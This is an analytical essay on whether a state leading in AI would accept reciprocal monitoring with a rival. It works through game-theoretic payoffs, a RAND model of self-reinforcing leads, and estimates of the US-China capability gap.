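# When a temporary AI lead becomes a durable monopoly: when states would or would not accept reciprocal monitoring

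## What a lead, a monopoly and a monitoring arrangement are

Reciprocal monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which two states each let the other learn specified facts about their AI programmes. Suppose one state has the most capable AI in the world, about eight months ahead of its nearest rival's. The rival proposes that each government monitor the other's programme so that neither is taken by surprise. The leading government must accept, refuse or bargain.

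Whether the leading state accepts monitoring depends a good deal on whether it expects its eight-month lead to fade or grow. If the lead will fade anyway, the leader gives up little by agreeing now, and it can monitor a rival that will soon catch up. If the lead will grow until no rival can counter it, the same agreement warns the rival, perhaps early enough for it to respond. The rival weighs the same possibilities from the opposite position. Neither government knows whether the lead will fade or grow.

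Most writing on the subject is about the United States and China. Few states have the laboratories, data centres and chip factories that the most advanced systems require. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, judged the United States and its allies best placed to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, and thought China might be able to compete. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) singles out the same two countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing infrastructure at roughly ten times China's, and private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, but it does not find a durable gap in capability to match.

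The belief that winning the AI race could be decisive has also been more visible on the American side. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis in early 2025, found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it wanted AI that would let one state dominate the rest.

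### Being ahead, staying ahead and winning

The leader is the state with the most capable AI, and the follower is the closest state behind it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of an agreed pause in AI development, distinguishes two meanings of "eight months ahead". The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the capability the follower has today. Catch-up time is how long the follower, working at full speed, would need to match the leader if the leader stopped. Catch-up time matters more for an agreement because it is how long the leader could pause and stay ahead.

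A first-mover advantage is what a state gains by reaching some level of AI before anyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats it as a number between 0, where the winner has no advantage over the loser, and 1, where the winner takes everything. The advantage might arrive suddenly. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on behalf of the research organisation RAND, Mitre (2025) raised the possibility of a decisive "wonder weapon". He opened with the case of a company whose next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human ones, which he said could disrupt the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

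An advantage of that kind could be very large and still not last. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes a race driven by the expectation of an advantage that is both overwhelming and enduring, and each of these properties needs its own evidence. A lead is durable if the follower can no longer close it by its own efforts within the time that matters. A monopoly is the extreme case, in which only one state has a class of system and can continue to keep it from everyone else.

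*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "durable lead assumption" for the idea that a temporary lead will become permanent. People who make this assumption cite export controls on advanced chips and the cost of data centres. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes another way a lead could become permanent. The leader might reach a point after which its own AI lets it keep or widen its advantage indefinitely. The paper lists Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among those who think a temporary lead could become durable.

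Winning outright is an even stronger idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder to "achieve complete world domination". Later writers have applied the term to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely, which makes durability part of the definition.

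A lead can still be durable or decisive without being both. A three-month lead would be decisive if the leader could disarm its rival in that time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of only months could be enough if AI progress became explosive. But a twenty-year lead might not be decisive if the follower could still destroy the leader's cities.

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for better AI to give a state power over a rival. The gain in military capability has to be very rapid or sudden, because other states could match or interfere with a gradual one. It also has to overcome existing deterrents, above all the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that very advanced AI might be decisive against a rival with today's systems but not against one whose AI is only slightly behind. It also discusses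 the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, which a lead in software does not supply by itself.

Mateusz raises the same doubt with the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have responded violently to every attempt at contact. The example is limited evidence because industrial states have had little reason to insist on contact, and Mateusz concedes something similar. The nuclear condition is the serious one. A leader would have to be very sure it had met that condition before acting on its advantage, and a rival that suspected the leader might be about to act could not safely wait for proof.

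### Three levels of arrangement

Monitoring arrangements vary widely in how much they require of states. The weakest form is notification, in which a state reports events in its own programme. An example is the communication channel for AI incidents on which the United States and China agreed in September 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese side's brief statement of it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Notification requires the leader to be somewhat open about its own accidents, but the leader still decides what to report. It is therefore useful for calming a crisis but nearly useless for detecting a secret advance, which no government would report.

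Under observation, each state can check the other's AI development for itself, but neither accepts any limit on its own. Each side might declare its computing power and admit inspectors to count chips and audit data centres, while both went on developing as fast as they liked. The leader could still race but could no longer do so in secret, because its rival would learn roughly how large the effort was and whether it was growing. The leader would learn the same about the follower.

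Under a verified limit, each side restricts development and checks that the other complies. Gan's test case is Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. Washington and Beijing would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would halt frontier development in 2035, once AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, developers would train new models only in audited clusters, and research would be open to view. The inspections resemble those in the observation example, but the leader would give up much more, because it would also lose the chance to extend its lead for five years.

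Any of these is a warning-based arrangement if its purpose is to alert the other side in time to respond, whether or not it also limits development.

### What a warning is worth

Both sides fear a breakout, a secret or sudden advance meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. The response window is the time a state has to detect a breakout and act before it succeeds.

Suppose both states have paused, and the follower, working in secret, needs eight months to catch up. Inspectors discover the work after six months, but the leader needs three more to restart its own programme, so the warning is accurate but comes a month too late to save the lead. If inspectors had found the same evidence after four months, the leader would have restarted with a month to spare. A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to respond, so faster inspections and a faster restart can substitute for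 each other. Gan observes that a monitoring system can expose a secret advance and still leave the cheating country better off than if it had complied.

The government must also be willing to carry out the response when the time comes. A threat to restart will not deter anyone if the country making it would rather stay paused than accept the costs and dangers of a race.

The follower may be in a harder position. Suppose the arrangement only lets it observe the leader, and it learns that the leader has begun to pull away. If its own programme is already running at full speed, it cannot respond by speeding up. It would need another response, and *Against racing to AGI* mentions stealing the leader's models, sabotage and even military strikes. The leader can work this out too, and may take a request for warning as a request for time to interfere.

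### Why a deal that both prefer can fail

Two governments can both want an agreement and each still do better by cheating on it. The usual model of this is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's individually best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Gan applies it to the choice between pausing and advancing AI development. The table ranks each state's outcomes without monitoring, from first (best) to fourth (worst).

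| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | Mutual restraint: second for both | Follower's breakout: first for the follower, fourth for the leader |
| Leader advances | Leader's breakout: first for the leader, fourth for the follower | Open race: third for both |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets its first choice by advancing and its second by pausing. If the follower advances, the leader gets its third choice by advancing and its fourth by pausing. The leader therefore does better by advancing, whatever the follower does. The same is true for the follower, so both advance and get their third choice, although both would prefer mutual restraint, which has a lower risk of catastrophe and lower costs.

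Real governments may not rank the outcomes this way, and Katzke and Futerman think they should not. They argue that a race to superintelligence could bring war, loss of control over the system, or a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning state, so a government that understood these dangers would rank mutual restraint first, above advancing alone. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each state holds back as long as it believes the other will, and races otherwise. Monitoring then only has to show each side that the other is complying, because neither gains by cheating, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a state gains from cheating that goes unanswered, so inspection must be backed by a response.

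Their ranking holds only for a government that weighs those dangers as heavily as they do. Introducing a game-theory study of the AGI race in February 2026, RAND left two possibilities open. Each country might push ahead for fear of giving the other a decisive edge, or both might judge that the risks outweigh the benefits of moving first. A leader that thinks the dangers are small and expects to win everything fits neither case, and may prefer an open race to mutual restraint. Better inspection would not persuade that leader to negotiate, because its reluctance does not come from fear of being cheated.

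"Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, is the standard treatment of the broader difficulty. Fearon asked why states fight when war harms both sides and some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to fighting but can't reach one because at least one of them would have an incentive to break it. He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce the peace, neither can credibly promise to keep it.

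People often solve such problems by dealing with each other repeatedly and punishing whoever cheats. Fearon points out that this fails for the gunslingers, because the one who trusts wrongly may not survive to punish the other. The comparison with AI depends on the last step in the argument about leads. If a breakout would bring a decisive strategic advantage, the victim would have no later chance to retaliate, but if it would bring only a few months of better software, ordinary retaliation would still work.

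Fearon's second case involves a rising state and a declining one. The rising state may promise to be moderate later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, and the declining state knows this in advance. Fearon argues that the declining state may therefore attack early, even if it does not expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. Powell (2006) later argued that the same basic mechanism underlies this case and the gunslingers'. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to AI and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence.

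The states in Fearon's cases fully understand each other's power and motives, so more information alone will not solve their problem. Inspectors can tell a follower how many chips the leader has, but not how the leader will behave with a durable lead five years later. Monitoring can shorten the time during which a state could break its word without a response, which helps only while the other side is still able to respond.

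## When an AI lead fades and when it feeds itself

A follower's ability to respond depends on whether the leader's advantage shrinks or grows. Rivals usually erode a technological lead by copying the technology, hiring the people who built it and investing to catch up. But a lead can also bring in money, data and better research tools, and a leader that uses these to advance further may keep pulling away. Writers on AI strategy tend to choose between these two outcomes by intuition. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for RAND, models both in one set of equations, so readers can check which assumptions lead to which result.

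### RAND's model of a widening lead

The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do any work that people can. In the runaway case, which Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, the leader's early advantage reinforces itself, and the income gap widens until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term covers only income. Sytsma takes no position on whether a bloc a hundred times richer than its rival could also dictate to it, which would depend partly on deterrence.

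Three gaps drive the income gap. The technology gap, Δx, is how much better the leader's AI is. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more widely the leader has put AI to work in its economy. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more computing capacity the leader has to run AI on. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of leader to follower, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means about a hundred times as much. If investment responds to productivity immediately, the income gap, Δy, is Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh when a shortage of hardware limits deployment.

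Each gap then changes from year to year as follows:

Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, an outside boost that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, the lead depends only on the other terms.

The three λ terms describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. A negative λx means the follower catches up in technology through imitation and its own research. At −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is the mechanism behind an "intelligence explosion".

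The remaining terms link the gaps to one another. Better AI attracts more users (ρ), and wide use produces data and experience that improve the next generation of AI (β). A richer bloc spends more on chips and data centres (μ). The last term, τ, is how strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment.

### Two thresholds

Suppose that hardware is plentiful and both technology and deployment gaps would shrink if left alone. A small advantage in technology widens deployment, and wider deployment improves the technology, so the two effects multiply. Sytsma shows that the lead grows when

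βρ > λxλz.

The right-hand side is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. It measures the combined strength of the two forces that close the gaps, which are imitation and catch-up by slower adopters. The leader can still pull away when both forces are working normally.

Hardware is scarce, in the model's sense, once the leader's advantage in deployment has outrun its advantage in computing capacity. Wanting to deploy more AI then achieves nothing without more chips, and the loop has to run through money. Higher income buys hardware, hardware permits wider use, and wider use improves the technology. The lead grows when

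βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The bracketed term is the rate at which the hardware gap closes, minus what the leader's reinvestment adds back. Scarcity usually helps the follower, because income turns into data centres slowly. In the simulations, μ is never above 0.1, whereas ρ can be as high as 1. But if the leader reinvests enough, the shortage can keep its rival out.

Both inequalities apply only when the gaps' effects on themselves add up to decay (λx + λz < 0, or λx + λh + μ < 0). When they add up to growth, the lead widens regardless of the products' values. Within the ranges that Sytsma simulates, λz and λh + μ never rise above zero, so any positive λx is enough to widen the lead.

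Sytsma describes several archetypes, each a coherent guess about how AI might develop. Putting their numbers into the two inequalities gives these results.

| Archetype | λx | Hardware plentiful: βρ against λxλz | Hardware scarce: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.005 against 0.0625: converges | 0.0005 against 0.06: converges |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.08 against 0.0225: diverges | 0.01 against 0.015: converges |
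| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.81 against 0.04: diverges | 0.09 against 0.02: diverges |
| Intelligence explosion | +0.10 | 0.01 against −0.01: diverges | 0.015 against 0.005: diverges |

In the scaling wall archetype, AI progress runs into limits and deployment teaches developers almost nothing, so the reinforcing loop has less than a tenth of the strength it would need to make a lead run away. In the development flywheel, the loop is strong enough. Sytsma deliberately gave this archetype fast imitation to show that a lead can run away even while knowledge is spreading. Sytsma set both β and ρ at 0.9, but values just above 0.2 for each would be enough, and nobody has measured either number.

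The stable gap is the most instructive of the four. Suppose that Δx and Δz are both 0.5 when the head start ends and hardware is plentiful. Imitation takes 0.075 a year off the technology gap (0.15 × 0.5), but learning from deployment adds 0.1 (0.2 × 0.5), so the gap widens. If hardware is scarce instead, and Δx and Δh are both 0.5, the technology gap still widens at first. But the leader's extra income adds only 0.05 a year to the hardware gap, while the follower's own building takes off 0.075, so the hardware gap shrinks and eventually the technology gap does too. The AI and the rate of imitation are the same in both cases, and only the supply of chips differs.

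A lead that counts as convergent in the model can still fade too slowly to reassure a follower. Solving the equations for the stable gap with scarce hardware shows that the slowest-fading part of the lead halves only about every thirty years, which makes the lead durable for any government's purposes.

### What the simulations found

Most of the parameters are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years each time. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to productivity either quickly or slowly, giving eight combinations.

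In each combination, between 20 and 24 per cent of runs converged. The share in which the leader reached a hundredfold income gap by year 20 ranged from 39 per cent, with a three-month head start and slow investment, to 62 per cent, with a two-year head start and fast investment. In the remaining runs, the feedback was strong enough to widen the lead, but at year 20 the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer, which few people would call dominance.

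The length of the head start hardly affected how often leads faded. With fast investment, the lead faded in 20.4 per cent of runs after a three-month head start and in 21.6 per cent after a two-year one. A longer head start mainly made the runaway cases more extreme. So a government with an eight-month lead can learn more about whether it will last from the feedbacks behind it than from its length.

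Self-improving technology was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 per cent. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for two. Flywheels seldom lasted because deployment soon outran the supply of chips. Sytsma is right that a lead can run away without self-improvement, but in these simulations such a lead rarely reached a hundredfold gap. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to that gap at about 10 years with self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improvement took as little as three years.

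These shares partly reflect the range of λx that Sytsma chose, so they don't show that a hundredfold gap is about as likely as not. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Technology is self-improving when λx is above zero, so five eighths of the runs had self-improving technology by construction. Only the other three eighths could converge, and between half and two thirds of them did.

A reader can undo this choice by reweighting the runs. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those, or 78 per cent, reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, which is between 5 and 6 per cent. Someone who thinks self-improvement has a one-in-ten chance of outpacing imitation would put the overall chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 per cent, and someone who thinks it has a nine-in-ten chance would put it at about 71 per cent. These figures still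 depend on how Sytsma drew the other parameters, including β and ρ, which were drawn evenly from 0 to 1 for lack of data.

Sytsma's highest value for λx, 0.50, starts from an estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma then assumes that automating AI research makes this progress four times as fast for the leader alone, which adds three times the original rate. Half of the progress counts towards the quality of AI in the economy, and the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after imitation. Multiplying these (0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4) gives about 0.53, which is rounded down. The quarter is a guess, and it matters more than anything else in the calculation. If the follower could copy the whole speed-up, λx would not be positive.

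The model also leaves out some of what a worried follower would do. It includes no allies or third countries, and catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if catching up did get easier, many of the endless divergences would become very large but finite gaps.

### Acting after the gap has opened

Sytsma also tested two responses by a follower that acts late, once the leader's income is already five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware supply. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards, procurement rules and similar measures to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

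With self-improvement, the strongest version of denial prevented a hundredfold gap in only 11.5 per cent of cases, and when it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. Containment prevented the gap in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. Strong denial worked in about a quarter of the self-improving cases when the follower acted earlier, at a much smaller gap. Without self-improvement, strong denial worked in 93 per cent of cases, although that figure rests on only about eighty runs.

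The measures do poorly against self-improvement partly because they are mild. Even strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, and λx may be as high as 0.50, so in most runs the technology gap kept reinforcing itself. A harsher response might achieve more, but Sytsma already assumes that the follower has power over the leader's hardware. China may not have that power, since the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Either way, a follower that doesn't respond until the gap appears in its income statistics will probably be too late.

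### How far behind China is

The parameters describe future AI, so present measurements can't settle them, but the present gap is a starting point. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into one capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses a similar figure from Epoch AI's Emberson and says that states' incentives when they sign an agreement may be sensitive to the size of the gap.

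Later estimates are similar. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In November, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution. The same month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind.

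Reports that give the gap as a percentage have been more dramatic. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that it fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record".

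These numbers can't all belong to one series, because 3 per cent is not a record low if the gap had already been 2 per cent. They also don't convert into time, because two models that both answer nearly every question on a test will have similar scores even if one is much better at harder work.

The strongest recent evidence that the American lead had vanished came in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. RANE's *China Moonshot's K3 Matches Capabilities of Advanced U.S. AI Models* (2026) reported that K3 ranked first on a ranking for code and third on one widely used index, slightly behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead American policymakers had relied on might be gone.

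*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that K3 did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use, and that a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index put the model exactly on the existing Chinese trend. The November estimates fit this calmer reading better than the July headlines do. On this evidence, the gap has not closed or clearly widened since 2023.

Even a careful estimate of a lead in months is somewhat imprecise, because companies release models in jumps and a trailing model's score seldom matches any earlier model's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that an analyst can compare the trailing model with the next model that scores above it, compare it with the next one below, or fit smooth curves to both countries' releases. The first two methods err in opposite directions, and scaling01 prefers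 the curves.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Epoch AI has found that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag equals about eight points. If progress became twice as fast and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow to about sixteen points. Sytsma's Δx is a gap in quality, so it would widen too.

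### The case that leads fade

The best argument that the American lead will not last starts from the fact that a large hardware advantage has produced only a small lead in capability. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* puts the figure at ten times. Yet the lead in capability is about seven months and has been for years. If hardware and deployment improved the technology as strongly as they do in the development flywheel, that lead should have widened by now.

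The way Moonshot built K3 strengthens the point. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* contrasts it with DeepSeek's R1 of January 2025, when a Chinese laboratory switched unusually quickly to a new kind of model. Moonshot instead scaled up known methods, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI had. Any follower that can execute those methods well can keep using them, whereas one that depends on clever surprises may run out.

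AI capabilities spread through several channels, and American companies control only some of them. One is the release of open-weight models, which others can run and modify on their own machines and which the developer cannot take back. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Another channel is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* considers distillation from Claude clearly part of the explanation for K3, but far from all of it.

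The sources of recent progress also suggest that a lead can fade. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Algorithms are easier to move across borders than data centres, and a follower that learns them may not need the leader's budget to use them.

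Sytsma's essay cites two earlier technological leads that faded. Britain lost its lead in industrial machinery despite trying to stop the technology from spreading, and American dominance in semiconductors eroded.

Sytsma's ranges are arguably tilted against fading. The fastest decay allowed for the technology gap, −0.30, corresponds to a half-life of about 2.3 years. Sytsma based it on how quickly ordinary research and development loses its value, but AI models lose theirs much sooner. Suppose instead that the technology gap would halve every year if left alone, which makes λx about −0.69. For the stable gap with plentiful hardware, the comparison is then 0.08 against 0.104 (0.69 × 0.15), so the gap converges instead of diverging. The development flywheel would still run away, at 0.81 against 0.14, and would do so even with β and ρ at 0.4 each, though no data show whether they are that high.

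This is a strong case for public models, and I don't expect a seven-month lead to become lasting dominance under present conditions. Its weak point is that part of China's progress may depend on America's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities that China produces with its own chips, talent and data from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other means. They think the important question is what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down.

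A steady lag does not answer that question. It could arise because the leader advances at a constant rate and the follower copies just fast enough to keep pace. If the leader slowed, a follower that relied on copying would soon run short of things to copy, while one with strong research of its own would overtake it. If the leader instead blocked distillation and guarded its research, the lag might lengthen. The leader can therefore partly control diffusion, though restricting it has drawbacks, and the past speed of diffusion is an uncertain guide to its speed in a more secretive race. Catch-up time is different from both the lag and the speed of diffusion.

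The other difficulty is that a state can match its rival's models without matching its economy. Sytsma points out in an essay that DeepSeek's efficiency narrowed the gap in capability but did not close the gaps in deployment or infrastructure. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion, more than twice the 2024 figure, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index. Spending on that scale could eventually start the hardware loop even if every new algorithm reached China within months. But China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology widely, and Sytsma allows that it could gain an advantage that way without the best models.

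### AI that speeds up AI research

Nothing above settles whether λx is positive or negative, which matters more in Sytsma's simulations than all the other parameters combined. The closest thing to evidence is the companies' own accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Completing more tasks does not necessarily make research as a whole go faster, because the steps that still need people can hold up the rest.

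*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, produced an above-trend result, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. In Sytsma's terms, that is closer to the hardware loop than to self-improvement.

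Then, in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two accounts may describe different months or use different definitions. I put more weight on the October account because it gives measurements and the November one does not, but I don't rule out that something changed.

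Even a large and undoubted speed-up would not make λx positive unless the leader kept most of it to itself. If a follower's AI models are only a few months behind, its researchers get much of the same help, so everyone speeds up and the leader may not pull away. Sytsma's assumption that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up therefore matters a great deal, and none of the companies' figures provide evidence about it.

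Kaplan's findings give reasons to think a lead could grow and reasons to think it could fade. If progress comes mainly from algorithms, then AI that is good at inventing algorithms could extend a lead quickly, without waiting for new data centres, but those algorithms could also leak quickly. Finding better algorithms still requires many experiments, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with seven times its rival's capacity can run more of those experiments, so a hardware advantage that has made little difference so far might matter more once AI can design and run them.

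### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the published measurements of the gap compare models that outsiders can use, so they miss companies' best systems when companies delay releasing them. RANE noted that the July rankings that put Kimi K3 near the top left out Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

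Chinese companies may also be withholding models, so the hidden gap may not be larger than the visible one. But if American companies are withholding more, the seven-month figure understates their lead, most of all in the case that matters, where a laboratory uses its best model for research and sells the public a weaker one. Followers also cannot learn from a withheld model by distilling it, because they cannot query it. Diffusion would then slow just as AI began to speed up the leader's research.

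Public tests would not show either change at first. The gap between released models could stay at seven months, or even shrink, while the leader's private lead grew. The American companies would know this and their government could find out, but the Chinese government would have to infer it from chips, electricity use, espionage and what the companies chose to publish.

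## How a leader weighs monitoring against the chance of winning outright

The leading government usually knows more than its rival about how far ahead it is, but it must still decide whether a chance of lasting dominance is worth more than an agreement. The choice is starkest when the agreement sets a verified limit, because the leader must stop trying to win while the limit lasts.

### The refusal threshold

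Let C be the value to the leader of mutual restraint, M of an uncontested win, and R of a lasting rivalry in which the two states share control. Let p be the leader's estimate of the probability that its lead will become durable if it refuses monitoring.

If the leader accepts, it gets C. If it refuses, it gets M with probability p and R with probability 1 − p. It therefore does better to refuse when

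pM + (1 − p)R > C, which is the same as p > (C − R)/(M − R).

The numerator is what the leader gains from restraint compared with continued rivalry, and the denominator is what it gains from winning. If restraint offers nearly as much as winning, the leader will refuse it only when nearly certain of winning.

Gan gives example payoffs for two rival states. Survival is worth 1 to a state and complete strategic control is worth 4. If neither state wins, they split the value of control equally. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value, and its probability is 10 per cent if both states pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8 and pausing reduces it by 0.2. For each state, mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, advancing while the rival pauses is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, and an open race is worth 0.6 × 3 −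 0.8 = 1.0.

These payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. The thresholds below come from putting Gan's payoffs into the refusal rule. Neither the rule nor the thresholds are Gan's.

The first threshold is 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. A leader that put its chance of lasting dominance at 60 per cent would accept the limit, and one that put it at 75 per cent would refuse. But this assumes that monitoring does not reduce either state's payoff. In Gan's example, enough monitoring to deter the follower from cheating reduces each state's payoff by about 0.86, more than half of what it gains from restraint, which lowers C to 1.638 and the threshold to 29 per cent.

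The value of winning, M, also needs correcting. The payoff of 3.2 assumes that the rival stays paused, but a leader that openly refuses to pause can't expect that. If winning carries the 40 per cent risk of a full race, M falls to 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2. This is less than the value of restraint, so no probability of winning would justify refusal if monitoring were free. With monitoring costs included, refusal is justified only if the probability of winning is above 53 per cent.

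| Risk of catastrophe on the way to a win | Monitoring | C | M | R | Leader refuses if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Free | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 68% |
| 20% | Costly | 1.638 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 29% |
| 40% | Free | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Never refuses |
| 40% | Costly | 1.638 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 53% |

The last row fits an open refusal best, but it leaves out the possibility of defeat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that at most one side can win and that it may not be the United States. With Gan's payoffs, losing a full race is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.2. A 10 per cent chance of losing would raise the threshold from 53 to 63 per cent.

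With free monitoring and the risk of a full race, a bigger prize would lower the threshold, but never below 50 per cent. If complete control were worth 40 instead of 4, the threshold would be 58 per cent. This is because a leader that shows restraint also keeps half of the prize, and is more likely to survive to enjoy it.

### What each level of arrangement takes from the leader

A leader that accepts notification or observation can continue racing, so it keeps some chance of winning. It has to judge how much the arrangement lowers that chance and whether the lower risk makes up for the loss.

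For a leader with an even chance of winning a full race, each percentage point off that chance lowers its expected payoff by 0.012 (a hundredth of M − R). Each point off the risk of catastrophe raises the payoff by 0.05 if the leader wins and 0.03 if the rivalry continues, or 0.04 on average. A notification channel that made catastrophe one point less likely would therefore be worth having even if it lowered the leader's chance of winning by three points. The actual reduction should be much smaller, because the leader decides what to report.

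Monitoring may have some benefit for a leader because, as Miles Brundage argues in a chapter of Perry World House's volume, Washington and Beijing each want the other to keep its AI under control. His suggestions include advance notice of major model releases and significant capability upgrades. Notice of an upgrade would disadvantage the leader more than a report of an accident, since the follower could learn from it that the leader was pulling away. Even an arrangement with little downside for the leader may come late, though. Brundage notes that governments set up nuclear hotlines only after the Cuban missile crisis.

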